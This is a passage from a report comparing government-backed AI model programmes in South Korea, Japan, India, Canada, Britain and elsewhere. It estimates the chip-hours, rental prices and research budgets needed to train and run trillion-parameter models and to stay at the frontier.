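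The South Korean government probably has its money, but it has not chosen a developer. It planned to open a tender after the budget vote, pick a winner as early as February 2027 and start in March, according to *South Korea plans to develop US$3.5 billion frontier AI model*, a Reuters report in The Standard. Single companies, consortia and special purpose companies may all apply, and the ministry wants start-ups to be able to take leading roles. Those terms would not exclude Motif or Naver. The ministry now also expects to name the two winners of the older contest in February, instead of at the end of 2026 as it first promised.

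Korean developers will also have a public customer. The September proposal included 250 billion won for "AI for All", a service that will offer the whole population chatbots and AI agents built on Korean models. Consortia led by Kakao, SK Telecom and the telecoms company KT will run it. The ministry expects the money to cover renting about 2,000 B200 chips, which it estimates can serve ten million users a day. The service gives the developers a reason to keep improving their models after the contest ends.

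### Japan's consortium

Japan brought industrial companies together in one developer instead of holding a contest. On 30 June 2026, the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry selected Noetra, a new company whose core members are SoftBank, Sony, NEC and Honda, as a recipient of support for domestic AI. The ministry expects to spend about 1 trillion yen over five years, including around 390 billion yen in the fiscal year ending in March 2027, according to News On Japan's *METI to Provide 1 Trillion Yen to SoftBank Alliance and Others*.

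At current rates 1 trillion yen is about $6.2 billion, more than South Korea's two programmes together. *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative* (Chen, 2026) reports that Noetra's funding after the first year depends on progress. Cutting that funding is the ministry's main means of discipline, but it would have no second team ready to take over. In South Korea, a team that falls behind loses its chips to a competitor.

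Forty-four companies and organisations have invested in Noetra to develop a Japanese multimodal foundation model. Mynavi News' *国産マルチモーダル基盤モデル開発へ ソフトバンクやソニーなど44社がNoetraに出資* (2026) lists manufacturers such as Hitachi, Nippon Steel, Fanuc and Kawasaki Heavy Industries, as well as AI developers such as Sakana AI and Preferred Networks. Many of the engineers are on secondment from the core companies, Preferred Networks and AIST, a national research institute.

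The membership reflects the goal of building "physical AI", which controls robots and other machines. Japan has few leading chatbot companies but many factories, and its manufacturers hold records of industrial work that developers elsewhere would find hard to get. Large Japanese companies have been wary of sending such data to foreign servers, according to The Decoder's *Steel giants, automakers, and banks plan to build Japan's answer*. Noetra is a developer they partly own, and it will process the data in Japan.

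The dates are a long way off. Noetra is starting on computers that Japanese providers already operate. It plans to begin building its own facility in April 2027, with about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips, and to switch it on in June 2028, according to NEC's *Noetra Launches Full-Scale R&D for Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model* (2026). The roadmap has three stages:

- From fiscal 2026, a series of reasoning models that handle Japanese well and can serve as the core of AI agents.
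- By fiscal 2028, a model that processes text, images, video and audio together.
- By fiscal 2030, a model that understands physical properties such as space and is ready for use in real surroundings.

The roadmap describes abilities but gives no model sizes. The widely repeated figure of about a trillion parameters comes from an earlier report on the venture, when SoftBank had only eight partners and the target date was the end of the decade. Mistral released a model of that size in 2026, so a trillion parameters will hardly stand out by 2030. If Noetra succeeds, it will be because of its industrial data and robots.

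It is also unclear how freely others will be able to use the models. Noetra says it will release them in stages as research and practical use progress. 台灣產經新聞網's *日本44家巨頭結盟共組「Noetra」，斥資兆圓打造國家級AI平台，確立技術主權！* (2026) reports a promise to open them widely to Japanese companies, within the limits of Japan's foreign exchange and trade law. That could mean only domestic customers get access, which would be much more restrictive than releasing open weights.

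### India's subsidy, and whether Sarvam has delivered

Sarvam AI, a start-up in Bengaluru, announced on 30 July 2026 that it was building a model with more than a trillion parameters from scratch in India. Its co-founder and chief executive, Pratyush Kumar, said the model would be ready within six months, according to the Financial Express. Sarvam planned to train it on 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips and to focus on coding, cybersecurity, simulation and scientific reasoning.

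Sarvam has not finished the model. In October, Kumar said it should come out in February 2027. He said the company was "still setting up the GPU cluster" and that training usually takes three to four months once the cluster is ready. In late November he still described the model as a future product and put its cost at $150–200 million for data, computing and research, according to Mint's *Sarvam’s trillion-parameter model to cost $150-200 million, says co-founder Pratyush Kumar*.

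The original six months run until the end of January, so Sarvam had not missed its deadline as of early December. But by Kumar's estimate of training time, a February release requires the cluster to have been running by November at the latest. In mid-November Sarvam was still working with partners to bring the newest training hardware to India, according to Business Today's *Sarvam AI targets global inference players with Token Factory*, so a further delay seems likely. The number of chips should not be the obstacle, since Mistral says it trained a model of about this size on 3,800 Grace Blackwell chips.

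Sarvam has received less state support than its reputation as India's national developer suggests. The IndiaAI Mission, a government programme, let about 20 start-ups rent GPUs at a 40 percent discount. Sarvam used the discount to train its largest existing model, the 105-billion-parameter Sarvam 105B, which it released with open weights in February 2026. Kumar stressed that the government paid the subsidy to the cloud companies that supplied the chips and paid Sarvam nothing directly. He also said Sarvam bought the GPUs for its new commercial service without government support.

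This arrangement is cheap and low-risk for the government, which does not have to choose one developer and pays only for computing that a start-up uses. But it gives the government little control. The government owns no part of Sarvam through this scheme, and a discount on rented chips gives it no obvious way to make the company finish a trillion-parameter model.

Sarvam has to earn money from other products in the meantime. One is Token Factory, a service launched on 16 November that runs open-weight models for customers on GPUs in India. It offers Sarvam 105B alongside models from Google and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). Kumar argued in July that India cannot rely on such models permanently, saying that "maybe next quarter we will find that Chinese models have become closed".

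BharatGen, a government-funded consortium led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, is also building a trillion-parameter model, with more direct state involvement than India's other project of this size. According to Mint, no other Indian developer is attempting one.

### Canada's shareholding

On 29 October 2026 Prime Minister Mark Carney announced that Canada would invest in Cohere, a Toronto company that sells language models to businesses and governments. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026) describes a commercial investment of up to $1.6 billion in equity, alongside private investors including Nvidia, the telecoms company Bell and the German retail group Schwarz. BetaKit's *Cohere deal won’t be last time feds take stake* specifies that the amount is in Canadian dollars.

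Canada had already supported Cohere. In 2024 the government announced up to $240 million to increase the company's computing capacity, and in 2025 it signed an agreement to find uses for AI in public services. The new investment is far larger and makes the state a part-owner. According to BetaKit, it is probably the largest equity commitment a Canadian government has made to a technology company.

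The Canadian government will pay Cohere in stages, and Cohere will report regularly on a list of commitments, according to Global News' *Ottawa to invest up to $1.6B in Canadian AI firm Cohere*. Cohere has to create at least 1,000 technical jobs in Canada and commit at least $1.7 billion to computing infrastructure by 2030. It also has to stay headquartered and incorporated in Canada, invest in research partnerships and keep working with the Canadian AI Safety Institute.

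None of these commitments concerns a particular model, so Cohere does not have to reach a trillion parameters or a given score by a set date, as a Korean contestant effectively does. The government is backing the company and leaving the technical choices to its managers, which is sensible if officials are bad at making them. But Cohere could meet every target for jobs and spending and still fall further behind.

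How much influence the shares will give Canada is also uncertain. The AI minister, Evan Solomon, said that the investment gives Canadians "a seat at the table to control and build this technology". But Canada will be one investor among others, and Cohere announced in April that it would merge with the German developer Aleph Alpha and be "anchored in" both countries. Carney says that under the agreement Cohere will stay Canadian. The requirement that Cohere stay incorporated and headquartered in Canada does more to ensure this than a minority stake would, because it keeps the company under Canadian law.

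### Europe, Britain and the Gulf

France has the most advanced of these models, Large 4, which Mistral built mainly with private capital. The French and German governments support Mistral as customers. Unlike a grant, this support depends on the product being good enough to use.

The EU also co-funds OpenEuroLLM, a group of universities and companies that trains open models for European languages. Germany is also now linked to Cohere, a large Canadian developer, through Cohere's merger with Aleph Alpha and Schwarz's investment in Cohere.

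In June 2026 the British start-up Cosine presented Lumen Sovereign, which it calls Britain's first sovereign frontier model and plans to train on the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol. Eleven organisations, including BT, HSBC and BAE Systems, signed memoranda of understanding to help shape it (Constantin, 2026, *Cosine rallies UK giants to build a sovereign AI model*). Such memoranda usually express interest and do not oblige anyone to buy. Britain also has a separate public scheme that does not depend on such a model.

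By contrast, the first two contracts in the British government's £180 million procurement programme for sovereign AI do not require either company to train a large model. The Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026) announced them on 2 December. Arondite will receive £3.1 million for software that lets the armed forces swap one supplier's AI model for another's without replacing the systems underneath. Doubleword will receive £2 million to give the government access to leading open-weight models on computers in Britain. The contracts cost a tiny fraction of what Japan or South Korea plans to spend, and they directly address the risk of a sudden cut-off, provided that good open-weight models remain available.

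Gulf countries have spent mainly on computing. Abu Dhabi's government cloud, run by Oracle, can serve any model its owner installs. The emirate's Technology Innovation Institute has also published its own models, the Falcon series.

### China's place in other countries' programmes

China's leading developers include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and Alibaba. They are included here mainly because so many of the other programmes depend on their work, and less as a fifth form of state support. South Korea is measuring its new programme against Chinese open models. Naver left the Korean contest over its use of parts of an Alibaba model. Sarvam and Mistral both present themselves as alternatives to foreign AI, but they sell access to Chinese models alongside their own.

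Their licences are becoming more restrictive. Any company that sells access to AI models as a service and earns more than $20 million a year must negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot before offering Kimi K3, according to Kan and colleagues. Like Mistral's terms for Large 4, this requirement mainly affects the national cloud companies that many governments hope will supply local businesses.

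### Released and announced models

Developers have already published the following models, so others can test them. Of these, only Large 4 has a stated total of more than a trillion parameters.

| Country | Developer and model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training chips | Public money | Release terms | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | Mistral AI, Large 4 | 1,050 billion | 49–52 billion | 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell | Mainly private capital; governments are customers | Open weights; resale as a service needs an agreement | Weights released 29 October 2026 |
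| South Korea | SK Telecom, A.X K1 | 519 billion | 33 billion | 1,024–1,536 Nvidia H200 | Part of the contest budget of about $350 million | Open weights, Apache 2.0 | Released; SK Telecom published its successor, A.X K2, in July 2026 |
| South Korea | Motif Technologies, Motif 3 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Part of the same budget | Open weights | Released July 2026; eliminated in August |
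| India | Sarvam AI, Sarvam 105B | 105 billion | Not stated | GPUs rented through the IndiaAI Mission | 40 percent discount, paid to cloud companies | Open weights | Released February 2026; improved version in November |
| China | Z.ai, GLM 5.3 Flash | 320 billion | 18 billion | Not stated | Not stated | Mistral resells access | In commercial use |

The programmes below are planned or unfinished. Their parameter counts are targets, and several developers do not yet have the chips they need.

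| Country | Developer | Total parameters | Active parameters | Planned chips | Public money | Release terms | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Not yet chosen (frontier AI programme) | Not set | Not set | 10,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin | 4.7 trillion won in equity, with matching private money | Not set | Budget passed; planned start in March 2027 |
| Japan | Noetra | About 1 trillion | Not stated | About 27,500 Nvidia Rubin | Up to 1 trillion yen over five years | Release in stages; terms open | Early development; own data centre due in June 2028 |
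| India | Sarvam AI | More than 1 trillion | Not stated | 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell | No direct funding reported | Not stated | Unfinished; target February 2027 |
| India | BharatGen | About 1 trillion | Not stated | Not stated | Government-funded; amount not stated | Not stated | In development |
| Canada | Cohere | No target attached to the investment | Not stated | Not stated | Up to 1.6 billion Canadian dollars in equity | Not stated | Investment announced October 2026, to be paid in stages |
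| United Kingdom | Cosine, Lumen Sovereign | Not stated | Not stated | Isambard-AI supercomputer | Amount not stated | Not stated | Announced June 2026 |

The governments in the second table are paying for different things. Japan's funding covers five years and depends on progress, while South Korea's is mostly for a single purchase of chips, which private investors have to match. Canada is buying a stake in a company that already has products and customers, and could in principle sell that stake later. Every planned chip named in the table comes from Nvidia, which also invests in Cohere and is a partner of Noetra.

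## What it costs to train one trillion-parameter model

Renting the chips for one training run of a model like Mistral's Large 4 would cost between $16 million and $66 million at prices from the second half of 2026. That is at most about 2 percent of what South Korea has budgeted for its frontier programme, and an even smaller share of Japan's plan. Anyone can make this estimate from published specifications by dividing the number of arithmetic operations that training needs by the number one chip completes in an hour, then multiplying the resulting chip-hours by the hourly rent.

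### Counting the operations

Engineers usually estimate the computation for a training run with a short formula:

Training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training takes per active parameter for each token. When a token passes through the model, each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Training then goes through the network in reverse to work out how to adjust the parameters. This reverse pass takes about four operations per parameter, because at each layer the computer calculates both how the parameters should change and what correction to pass back to the layer before.

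This formula counts only active parameters. A.X K1 and A.X K2 both use 33 billion per token, so by this formula they require the same amount of compute per training token, even though A.X K1 has 519 billion total parameters and A.X K2 has 688 billion.

The formula is approximate. It omits the computation for comparing each token with earlier ones, which is a small share of the total for short passages and a larger share for long documents. Measured chip time is better when available, and *Puro-2B* (2026), which compares the training costs of small models, uses it for its own model instead of the formula.

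For A.X K1, 6 × 33 billion × 10 trillion comes to about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, or two trillion trillion operations. SK Telecom's *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) gives a planned budget of 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The company based this on the computing it would have available rather than what the model would need, multiplying 1,024 chips by 75 days and by the expected speed of each chip. The training stages it lists add up to 9.3 trillion tokens rather than 10 trillion, which would lower the formula's result to 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. An estimate of this kind is accurate to within perhaps a third.

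### From operations to chip-hours

Nvidia rates the H200 at about 990 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers and twice that with 8-bit numbers. Large training runs fall far short of these speeds because the chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. A mixture-of-experts model increases the waiting, since each token has to be sent to the chips that hold its experts.

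SK Telecom initially got 95 trillion operations per second from each H200. It then spread each set of experts over eight chips instead of 32 and divided the model's layers into more stages, which raised the speed to 261 trillion. Using 8-bit numbers and merging some calculations raised it to 302 trillion, about 30 percent of the chip's 16-bit rating or 15 percent of its 8-bit rating. This was still below the 384 trillion the company had planned for, based on the efficiency of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Several days into the run, it increased the number of chips from 1,024 to 1,536 to finish on time.

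Dividing 2 × 10^24 FLOP by 302 trillion operations per second gives about 1.8 million chip-hours. Multiplying the number of chips by the length of the run gives a higher figure. Over 73 days, 1,024 chips provide 1.8 million chip-hours and 1,536 provide 2.7 million. The company added the extra chips early, so the true figure should be close to 2.6 million.

The cost estimate should use the calendar figure, since a customer pays for a chip whether or not it is doing useful work. That figure implies that the H200s averaged about 210 trillion useful operations per second over the whole run, compared with the 302 trillion the company had measured on a 64-server cluster with short passages of text. Longer passages, a larger cluster and restarts after faults could all have lowered the average.

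A.X K2 needed only a third as many chip-hours. According to SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), pre-training (the first pass over text) took 512 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips about 70 days, or 860,000 chip-hours, for 8.2 trillion tokens. That is 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP by the formula, so each B200 averaged about 520 trillion useful operations per second, two and a half times as many as an H200 in the earlier run. Much of the gain came from the B200's higher speed. Its larger memory also let the company divide the model into fewer stages, so the chips were idle less often.

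### What a chip-hour costs

The price of renting an H200 has risen steeply since SK Telecom trained A.X K1 in late 2025. Amazon Web Services (AWS) then charged $34.61 an hour for a reserved server with eight H200s, or $4.33 per chip. In January 2026 it raised the price to $39.80, or $4.98 per chip, according to ITPro's *AWS just quietly increased EC2 Capacity Block prices*. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* reported that the Amsterdam cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand price from $4.50 to $5.40 on 1 October. On 28 November, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gave the going rate as $6.88 but did not name the index it used.

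Pre-training A.X K1 for 2.6 million chip-hours would have cost about $11 million at AWS's late-2025 price. The same run would cost $14 million at Nebius's current price and $18 million at the November rate.

SK Telecom may not have paid any of these amounts. It procured its own chips, so the rent is better understood as the market value of the computing the run used. Large customers also pay less than advertised prices. In mid-October, the median advertised price to rent an older H100 was $3.53 an hour, while an index of actual transactions stood at $2.74, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

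Long contracts can be cheaper still, if the customer signs at the right time. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* found that a one-year H100 contract cost $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 by the following March. Shanghai Metals Market's *A100 monthly rental prices catch up, H200 long-term contract leasing exceeds 130,000* reported that a provider in north-western China offered H200s on a five-year contract at about 22.92 yuan (a little over $3) an hour. But a developer that needs chips for only ten weeks won't save money with a five-year contract unless it has other work for them afterwards.

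When South Korea's science ministry announced the results of the model contest's second round in August 2026, it estimated that renting 1,000 B200s for six months would cost about 40 billion won per team, Seoul Shinmun (2026) reported. That is 4.38 million chip-hours at about 9,100 won each, or about $6.80 at the exchange rate that press reports used for the frontier programme's budget (about 1,340 won to the dollar).

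That estimate is in line with market prices at the time. The data company Silicon Data put the B200's rental price at $5.50 to $5.80 an hour in early August, according to UDN's *算力仍缺、輝達舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升*, and Nebius was charging $7.15 on demand. At the ministry's price, pre-training A.X K2 would have cost about 7.9 billion won, or $5.8 million.

B200 prices have also risen since. Nebius' *AI Cloud pricing* lists the chip at $8.50, and EconoTimes reported a November rate of $9.52. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) takes a price of $14.21, near the top of the market, from AWS's price list for reserved chips. Even the lowest of these prices is well above what a developer would have paid a year ago. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, citing Ornn Data, said rents had climbed 160 percent for H200s and 120 percent for B200s since January 2026, according to Asianet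 Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*.

When chip rents rise, governments that budget in advance get fewer chip-hours for the same sum in won or yen. Programmes that rent chips will be affected sooner than those that have already bought them.

### A model the size of Large 4

The table shows the cost of training a model of Large 4's design, with the lower count of 49 billion active parameters, on 15 trillion and 30 trillion tokens. The token counts are assumptions, not Mistral's figures. The table also assumes the developer gets as much computation out of each B200 as SK Telecom did with A.X K2. The three prices come from the Korean ministry, Nebius and AWS.

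| Pre-training run | Training FLOP | B200 chip-hours | At $6.80 | At $8.50 | At $14.21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A.X K2: 33 billion active, 8.2 trillion tokens | 1.6 × 10^24 | 0.86 million | $5.8 million | $7.3 million | $12 million |
| Assumed: 49 billion active, 15 trillion tokens | 4.4 × 10^24 | 2.3 million | $16 million | $20 million | $33 million |
| Assumed: 49 billion active, 30 trillion tokens | 8.8 × 10^24 | 4.7 million | $32 million | $40 million | $66 million |

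Mistral's Grace Blackwell chips combine a graphics processor of the same generation as SK Telecom's B200s with an Nvidia central processor. If each of Mistral's 3,800 chips worked as fast as a B200, the smaller run would take 26 days and the larger one 51. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* listed systems of this type at $10.58 per processor-hour before its October price update. At that price, the smaller run would cost $25 million and the larger one $49 million. Mistral trained in its own data centres, so its actual costs were different.

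The cost of training depends on the type of chip as well as its hourly rent. On H200s running at A.X K1's average speed, the two assumed runs would need 5.8 million and 11.6 million chip-hours. At Nebius's price they would cost $31 million and $63 million, over 50 percent more than on its B200s, although an H200 costs much less by the hour. A country that has to use older chips, because of its budget or American export rules, pays more for the same model.

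Sarvam plans to use 10,000 Blackwell chips for its trillion-parameter model. Running them for three to four months would provide 22 to 29 million chip-hours, which would cost $147–196 million at the Korean ministry's price. Rent alone would use up nearly the whole budget of $150–200 million.

Perhaps Sarvam will pay less for its chips, or use some of them only part of the time. It may also be planning a model that takes much more computation to train. At A.X K2's efficiency, 22 million chip-hours would supply over four times the computation of the larger run in the table. Sarvam has not said how many of the model's parameters will be active, so outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right.

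### What developers have disclosed

The best-known published figure comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It reported that the full training of DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, took 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. *DeepResearchEval* (2026) quotes this figure and the widely repeated conversion to about $5.6 million, which assumes a rent of $2 per GPU-hour.

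DeepSeek-V3 therefore took slightly more chip-hours than A.X K1. The dollar figure is out of date. If an H800 rents for about as much as an H100, the same hours would have cost $7.6 million at the October transaction price and $12.5 million at Nebius's list price. Chip-hours are more useful to disclose because readers can convert them to dollars using prices from any date.

Adapting an existing model costs far less. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes an Indian model whose developers continued training from existing weights. The stages it lists add up to about 53,000 H200-hours, or roughly $290,000 at Nebius's current price. A.X K1 took fifty times as many chip-hours, though the two models are hardly comparable. The Indian model's main stage covered 974 billion tokens in 25,000 hours, and applying the formula in reverse to those figures suggests that the model has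 only a few billion active parameters.

SK Telecom's disclosures are unusually useful because they include the numbers of chips, training days and tokens, which outsiders can check against one another. Kan and colleagues conclude from the Korean contest that training a decent model from scratch "may be cheaper than most think", and the arithmetic supports that conclusion for the final training run.

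### What these figures leave out

Developers train smaller models to test a design before the main run, and some of their runs fail. SK Telecom used a 20-billion-parameter model to compare ways of stabilising training before choosing one method for A.X K2. The accounts for the Indian model explicitly exclude tests, discarded runs, retries and experimental branches.

The experiments reported in *LinMix* (2026), a study of how to mix training data, took about 34,000 chip-hours, but the whole project used about 51,000, including preliminary work and failed jobs. Its largest models had 4 billion parameters, so the ratio may not hold for a national programme.

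The Korean contest offers a rough comparison at larger scale. Each team received about 768 B200s in the first half of 2026, which would provide about 3.4 million chip-hours over six months. The pre-training run described in SK Telecom's technical report on A.X K2 took 860,000 chip-hours, about a quarter of that total if the company had the full allotment for the full period. The rest would have been available for experiments, data preparation and post-training.

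Post-training adds more for some models than others. SK Telecom used about 0.3 trillion of A.X K2's 8.5 trillion tokens for post-training, less than 4 percent. For the Indian model, training on example answers took almost a third of the recorded chip-hours. Token counts understate the chip time reinforcement learning needs, because the model must generate attempts before learning from them, and generating text one token at a time uses chips inefficiently.

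Data can cost more than the chips. The South Korean government spent about $45 million on data in the contest's first round, enough to pre-train A.X K1 three times at Nebius's current price. Kan and colleagues report that each team also got about $2 million to buy its own data.

Preparing the data also takes computing. For A.X K2, SK Telecom started with about 16.2 trillion tokens, roughly twice as many as it had the computing power to train on. It used a small model to score documents for educational value and difficulty, and other models to write synthetic text. The 860,000 chip-hours exclude all of this work. They also exclude salaries, and a team of experienced researchers may cost as much in a year as the final run.

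The price of a training run covers only the cost of repeating it when the data, the code and a design known to work are already in place. A ministry starting from nothing should expect to pay several times as much for its first model.

### Memory, and the cost of running the model

The memory needed for training depends on the total parameter count, unlike the computation. For A.X K1, SK Telecom stored a precise copy of each parameter (four bytes), its latest correction (four bytes) and two running averages of past corrections (two bytes each). At 12 bytes per parameter, a model with 1.05 trillion parameters would need 12.6 terabytes, not counting memory for the text being processed. That would fill the memory of more than eleven servers, each with eight H200 GPUs.

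Running the finished model takes much less hardware than training it. At one byte per parameter, the weights of Large 4 occupy 1.05 terabytes. RunsOn's *p5en EC2 instance family* lists an AWS server with eight H200s, each with 141 gigabytes of memory, for a total of 1.13 terabytes. The weights fit on that server but take up 93 percent of its memory.

The remaining 78 gigabytes must hold everything else, mainly the intermediate results that the model stores for each conversation so that it does not reprocess earlier tokens each time it produces a new one. These results take up more memory as conversations get longer and more people use the server at once. An organisation with many users would therefore want a second server, newer chips with more memory, or a compressed model. At half a byte per parameter, the weights take up 525 gigabytes. SK Telecom says that compressing A.X K2 to this precision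 lowers its accuracy by less than one point.

At Nebius's price, an eight-chip H200 server costs $43 an hour, or about $380,000 for a year of continuous use. RunsOn lists the AWS server at $67.73 an hour on demand, or nearly $600,000 a year. A ministry could afford either, and would not have to pay for a training run.

Serving a whole population takes computation beyond the training run. Producing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, a third of what training on a token takes. Serving therefore matches the computation used in training once the model has processed three times as many tokens for its users as it was trained on.

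At the ministry's estimate of 9,100 won per chip-hour, renting the 2,000 B200s planned for South Korea's "AI for All" service would cost the government about 160 billion won ($119 million) a year. That is roughly four to seven times the one-time cost of training a model the size of Large 4 at the same price per chip-hour.

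## What it costs to reach the frontier and stay there

Renting chips to pre-train a model the size of Mistral's Large 4 would cost tens of millions of dollars. Leicht estimates that a new frontier developer outside the United States and China would cost about $500 billion over four years. Both figures can be right, because the first covers only a single run by a team that already knows what to do. Leicht's estimate also includes the research needed to work that out, on far bigger computers, and replacing the model every few months.

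Epoch AI's largest published estimate of the computation used to train any one model is about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, for xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025. That is nearly 60 times the larger of the two training runs assumed earlier for a model like Large 4. At the Korean ministry's price of $6.80 per chip-hour, and with the chips running at 35 percent of their peak speed, a run of that size would cost roughly $1.2 billion.

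Final training runs made up about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024. At that ratio, a developer that trains one model of Grok 4's size each year would spend $12 billion a year on research computing. The total over four years depends mostly on how fast the frontier advances. It would be $48 billion if annual spending stayed the same, $180 billion if it doubled every year and $480 billion if it tripled every year.

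### What laboratories spend on research

Before a final run, a developer tests ideas on smaller models, generates synthetic data and trains models that it never releases. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that the final runs of OpenAI's released models took 9.6 percent of that.

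Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to publish their accounts before listing in Hong Kong in January 2026. Over roughly a year, MiniMax spent $141 million on research computing and Z.ai spent $216 million. Final training runs accounted for an estimated 22.6 percent of that spending at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai. These estimates have wide margins of error, partly because neither company disclosed the training computation of every model.

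Reinforcement learning makes both the experiments and the final run more expensive because it uses chips inefficiently. Denain and Wu assume that chips reach a smaller share of their peak speed during reinforcement learning than during pre-training.

A developer's research spending can rise even when its final training runs use less computation. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used less computation for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's, while its research computing budget rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

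A newer cost is running AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, such as writing code and running experiments. Leicht says they already do much of the work in a leading laboratory, and every agent needs chips to run on. Anthropic seems to regard this work as essential. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's prospectus as saying that its core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that rivals will beat it if this plan fails.

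The prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October 2026, before selling shares to the public, also gives the best recent account of what a leading laboratory spends on computing. The table uses figures from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). The last two rows are the outlet's own estimates.

| Anthropic's computing costs | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
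|---|---|---|
| All computing and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |

Anthropic spent about two-thirds of its computing budget on training, research and its own use of Claude. That is roughly $12 billion a year, close to the estimate above for a developer that trains one model of Grok 4's size each year. Anthropic does not say how it divides this money between final training runs and experiments.

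Customers pay for nearly all of this research. Anthropic's revenue in the same six months was $16.29 billion, and its operating loss was $693 million, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026). A new national developer would have few customers at first, so taxpayers or investors would have to pay almost all of its costs until it had a model that people wanted to buy.

### How fast the bill grows

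Anthropic's spending on computing has quadrupled every year, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Epoch AI, 2026). You puts it at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the previous six months, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

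These totals include the cost of serving customers, so research spending may be growing at a different rate. At Anthropic, research spending grew faster than the total, rising almost fivefold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026.

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) projects that the cost of the most expensive training run will rise from $1.1 billion in 2026 to $6.6 billion in 2028. Over the same period, it projects that the cost of the leading cluster (the group of connected chips that trains the model) will rise from $5.7 billion to $20.6 billion.

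A developer has to commit to much of this spending before it knows whether it will need the chips. Anthropic says it buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. The deals named in its prospectus total about $800 billion and run as late as 2036, according to Tom's Hardware. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) counts a narrower set of seven contracts worth $630 billion and finds that Anthropic cannot cancel 70 percent of that amount. A government that votes on its AI budget once a year would struggle to make commitments like these.

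Staying at the frontier requires continued spending. Leicht thinks a new frontier model would help its owner for about three months before others moved ahead. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and its replacement, Fable 5.1, in September.

### Leicht's $500 billion estimate

Leicht published his estimate in June 2026, just after the US government's order led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5. He imagines a group of middle powers building a frontier developer together. He calls the numbers "an informed guess", says he is no expert on chips or data centres, and claims only to have the right order of magnitude.

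| Item | Cost over four years | What the money buys |
|---|---|---|
| Acquisitions | $25 billion | About half of the existing AI sector in these countries, including teams from companies such as Mistral and Cohere |
| Chips and data centres | $275–300 billion | About 3 million chips of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, drawing 5–6 gigawatts |
| Interim rental | $25 billion | Computing until the new data centres open, partly on public supercomputers |
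| Energy and grid | $13 billion | $3 billion for running costs and $10 billion for grids and power stations |
| Staff | $65 billion | Founders, researchers and engineers, plus compensation for the shares they give up |
| Foreign AI agents | $3 billion | Access to other developers' coding agents for the first 18 months |
| Political compensation | $80 billion | Cheaper electricity, payments to regions that host data centres, and money for people who lose out |
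| Total | $486–511 billion | |

The political compensation is the least certain cost. Leicht expects voters to turn against a project that raises power prices and threatens jobs, and he calls this money "effectively a package of bribes". Without the compensation, the project would still cost over $400 billion.

**Staff.** Leicht's total works out as follows:

- About seven founders would share $2.5 billion.
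- About 150 senior researchers would cost $10 billion.
- About 3,000 other staff would cost $40 billion, or $3.3 million per person per year.
- At least $10 billion would compensate recruits for shares they forfeit by leaving American companies.

His $10 billion figure for senior researchers does not match the salaries he gives. At $5–8 million a year each, 150 people would cost $3–5 billion over four years.

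Leicht's total staff budget, about $16 billion a year, also looks high compared with what existing developers spend. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $2.9 billion in 2025 on everything except computing, including staff. Leicht budgets more because American laboratories pay people largely in shares, which may become very valuable, while a public project would have to pay cash. That is a fair point, but he applies it to all 3,000 engineers, many of whom would probably accept less.

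Even so, computing costs more than staff. Staff made up 15 percent of MiniMax's expenses in the first nine months of 2025 and 23 percent of Z.ai's in the first half of that year, compared with 13 percent in Leicht's plan. Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at Nvidia, said that for his team "the cost of compute is far beyond the costs of the employees" (Buntz, 2026, *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development*).

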